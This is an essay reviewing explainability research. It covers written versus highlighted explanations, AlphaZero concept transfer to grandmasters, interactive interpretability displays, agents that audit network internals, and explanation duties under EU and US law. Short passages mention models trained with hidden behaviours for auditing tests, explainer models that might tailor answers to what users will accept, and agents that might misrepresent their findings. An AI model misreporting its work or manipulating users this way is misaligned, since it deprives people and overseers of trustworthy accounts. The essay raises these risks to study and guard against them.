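### Faithful or intelligible

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026) describes a choice that designers face between two kinds of explanation. Highlighting the words that most affected a classifier may be faithful, but it often makes little sense to users. An explanation in everyday terms is easier to follow but may not match the model. The paper favours everyday terms for the general public and calls formal faithfulness "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for helping people make sense of a system.

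Its example is the detection of fake product reviews. Real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so highlighted words tell a shopper little. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fakes and found cues such as a lack of detail from experience or a tone that resembles advertising. They then used ChatGPT to write explanations in two stages:

1. The first stage classifies the review and explains the verdict using the cues from the interviews.
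2. The second stage rewrites that explanation for shoppers who have to decide quickly. It receives only the first stage's output, not the review.

When one stage selects the content of an explanation and a second stage words it, the second stage has less opportunity to add new reasons. Designers can also adapt the wording to different readers without changing the content.

In the evaluation, 166 online shoppers compared ChatGPT's written explanations with highlighted words for six reviews. They favoured the written explanations for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and help with decisions. But the highlighted words came from a different classifier, so the two kinds of explanation differed in model as well as format. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not show whether its explanations would help people notice an error. A persuasive explanation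 of a wrong verdict might instead make the error harder to notice.

In one question, participants chose which explanation made the AI's decision-making process more transparent. They had no way to judge this, and the instructions to ChatGPT were deliberately not designed to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. The study therefore measured plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and provides no evidence of faithfulness.

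The two-stage design would be more useful if the first stage took its content from tests of the model. Suppose an image classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them. If the content came from how people recognise wolves, the display would show ears and fur and would not reveal the flaw. If it came from an experiment in which replacing the snow changed the prediction, the second stage could present the classifier's reliance on snow in one sentence for the public and in detailed results for an engineer, and both versions would be faithful.

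### Whether readers can learn more

The argument from size depends on a reader's capacity being fixed. It is fixed in one respect, because a page of text can single out only a limited number of functions, whatever language the writer and reader share. But learning changes which functions have short descriptions. For example, a chess player who knows what a fork is can understand from that one word a pattern that would take a paragraph to explain to a beginner.

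Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people new concepts of this kind from inside a neural network. They used AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game, and the researchers compared the ones it preferred with the ones it rejected. For each concept they looked for a simple vector *v* with

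*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's activations in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ its activations in a rejected one. Such a vector represents something that the preferred moves increase. For concepts that a good plan keeps low, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers kept only concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They didn't try to name these concepts. According to the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), labels would tend to oversimplify them. Instead, the researchers found chess positions that illustrated each concept and turned those positions into puzzles.

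Four grandmasters first solved puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

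Correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. One player found the right move for a concept about space before the lesson but missed a related one afterwards. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

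The experiment suggests that experts can learn something usable from the late layers of a deep network, even without a written explanation. It measured their performance on new positions, which is much better evidence than a user rating. But they were among the best chess players in the world, and each learned only three or four concepts.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the study, now focuses on teaching people at least some of what networks know. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. The excerpt contrasts Kim's work with the worries of Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen. Krenn expects computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, and calls this the "dystopia of future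 science". But he also thinks tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

According to the excerpt, science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster can use an idea they can't put into words, but scientists have to explain their methods to colleagues. Kim accepts that success isn't guaranteed, but wants people to keep the satisfaction of understanding something deeply.

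### Displays that answer questions

An interactive display can reduce how much people read by showing details only on request. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to predict a token. If software sorted these into groups of ten, then sorted those groups into groups of ten, and so on, six levels would be enough, and a reader could reach any neuron by reading at most 60 labels.

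The reader would then depend on the group labels. If each label had a 5% chance of misleading the reader, only about 74% of six-step searches (0.95^6) would end at the right neuron. Readers would also miss anything important in branches they had no reason to open. The spreadsheet that Chromik and colleagues tested was also interactive, and its users still predicted the model badly.

Interaction is most useful for narrowing the question. Sarkar notes that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that "why did you do this?" has countless valid answers. Users may therefore need new ways to specify which answer they want. Explaining why a model chose "Austin" and not "Houston" may require far fewer neurons than explaining why it chose "Austin", just as about 200 neurons were enough to explain the choice between "have" and "has".

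*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat interface where a user uploads a language model and asks about it in ordinary words. A second language model rewrites the question, and a router sends it to a suitable interpretability tool. The interface shows the tool's results as an interactive graphic with a written explanation.

A more ambitious proposal is for the model under study to teach its user. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a language model could track what the user knows and misunderstands during a conversation, and volunteer whatever would help. For example, a user who said they were unfamiliar with a topic would get a simpler explanation.

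*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises several objections. The explanation depends on how the conversation goes, so two people may get different explanations of the same output, and researchers would find it hard to repeat or compare the conversations. A fluent explanation might not match the computation that produced the output. Tailoring is also risky, because a model that can estimate what its user believes could give the explanation the user is most likely to accept.

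Basing every conversation about an output on the same stored measurements can reduce these problems. Users could then ask different questions, and a reviewer could still check all the answers against one record.

### AI agents as readers

AI agents can also read a network's internals on a person's behalf. An agent can go through hundreds of thousands of neuron labels, run ablations and report the result in a paragraph. Agents already write neuron descriptions and have found hidden motives in test models. The limit on how much a person can read then applies only to the agent's report, but that report can be wrong if the agent's tools misrepresent the network or if the agent misrepresents what the tools found.

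The second kind of error can be subtle. In the attribution graph for the Dallas question, one route to "Austin" ran through "Texas" and another went straight from "Dallas". An agent might report that the model identified the state and then produced its capital. This would be true, but a reader would conclude that the intermediate step was always necessary.

Small error rates also add up. If a report makes 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 67%. Linking each claim to the measurement behind it would let readers check the claims that matter most.

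A reviewer can estimate an agent's reliability without repeating all its work. If the reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. This check doesn't detect omissions. To test for those, developers can train a model to have a known hidden behaviour and see whether the agent reports it. They can also ask someone who has read only the report to predict the results of ablations that nobody has run yet.

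Access to the internals also doesn't guarantee a useful report, as the *Pando* benchmark showed.

### What applicants, engineers and auditors need

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a display suited to a regulator who wants to know why someone was denied a loan may not suit a data scientist debugging the model. Regulators, data scientists and rejected applicants need different information about the same lending network.

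For the applicant, the main legal example is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. It covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, if that person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

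Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, including the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. People could therefore dispute which decisions the right to an explanation covers in the meantime. Courts will also have to settle how specific the explanations must be.

The wording of Article 86 doesn't require an account of every layer. A lender might have to say that a network's risk score led an employee to reject the application, and that existing debts were the main reason for the score. A lender can still give such an explanation when the network is very deep, but the depth makes it harder to establish that the stated reason is true.

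US credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, usually no more than four, and lenders can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. A typical reason is that card balances are too high compared with credit limits. An applicant will probably take this as advice to pay off the balances, but a feature score can't reliably show whether that would help, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The lender could find out by running the network again with lower balances.

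An engineer needs to know which part of the system to change. Attribution graphs and neuron labels suit this work because an engineer can spend hours on one case and test each hypothesis by ablation. A partly wrong explanation can still help an engineer if it suggests the right experiment.

An auditor has to judge how the network treats all applicants, so explanations of individual decisions are weak evidence, particularly if the lender chose them and could leave out cases it would prefer not to show. To test whether an applicant's sex affects the outcome, the auditor can change only that fact in thousands of applications and count how many decisions change. This test requires access to the network but no understanding of its layers. It could still miss discrimination through other facts that reveal a person's sex, so the auditor should also compare the network's decisions and error rates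 for men and women.
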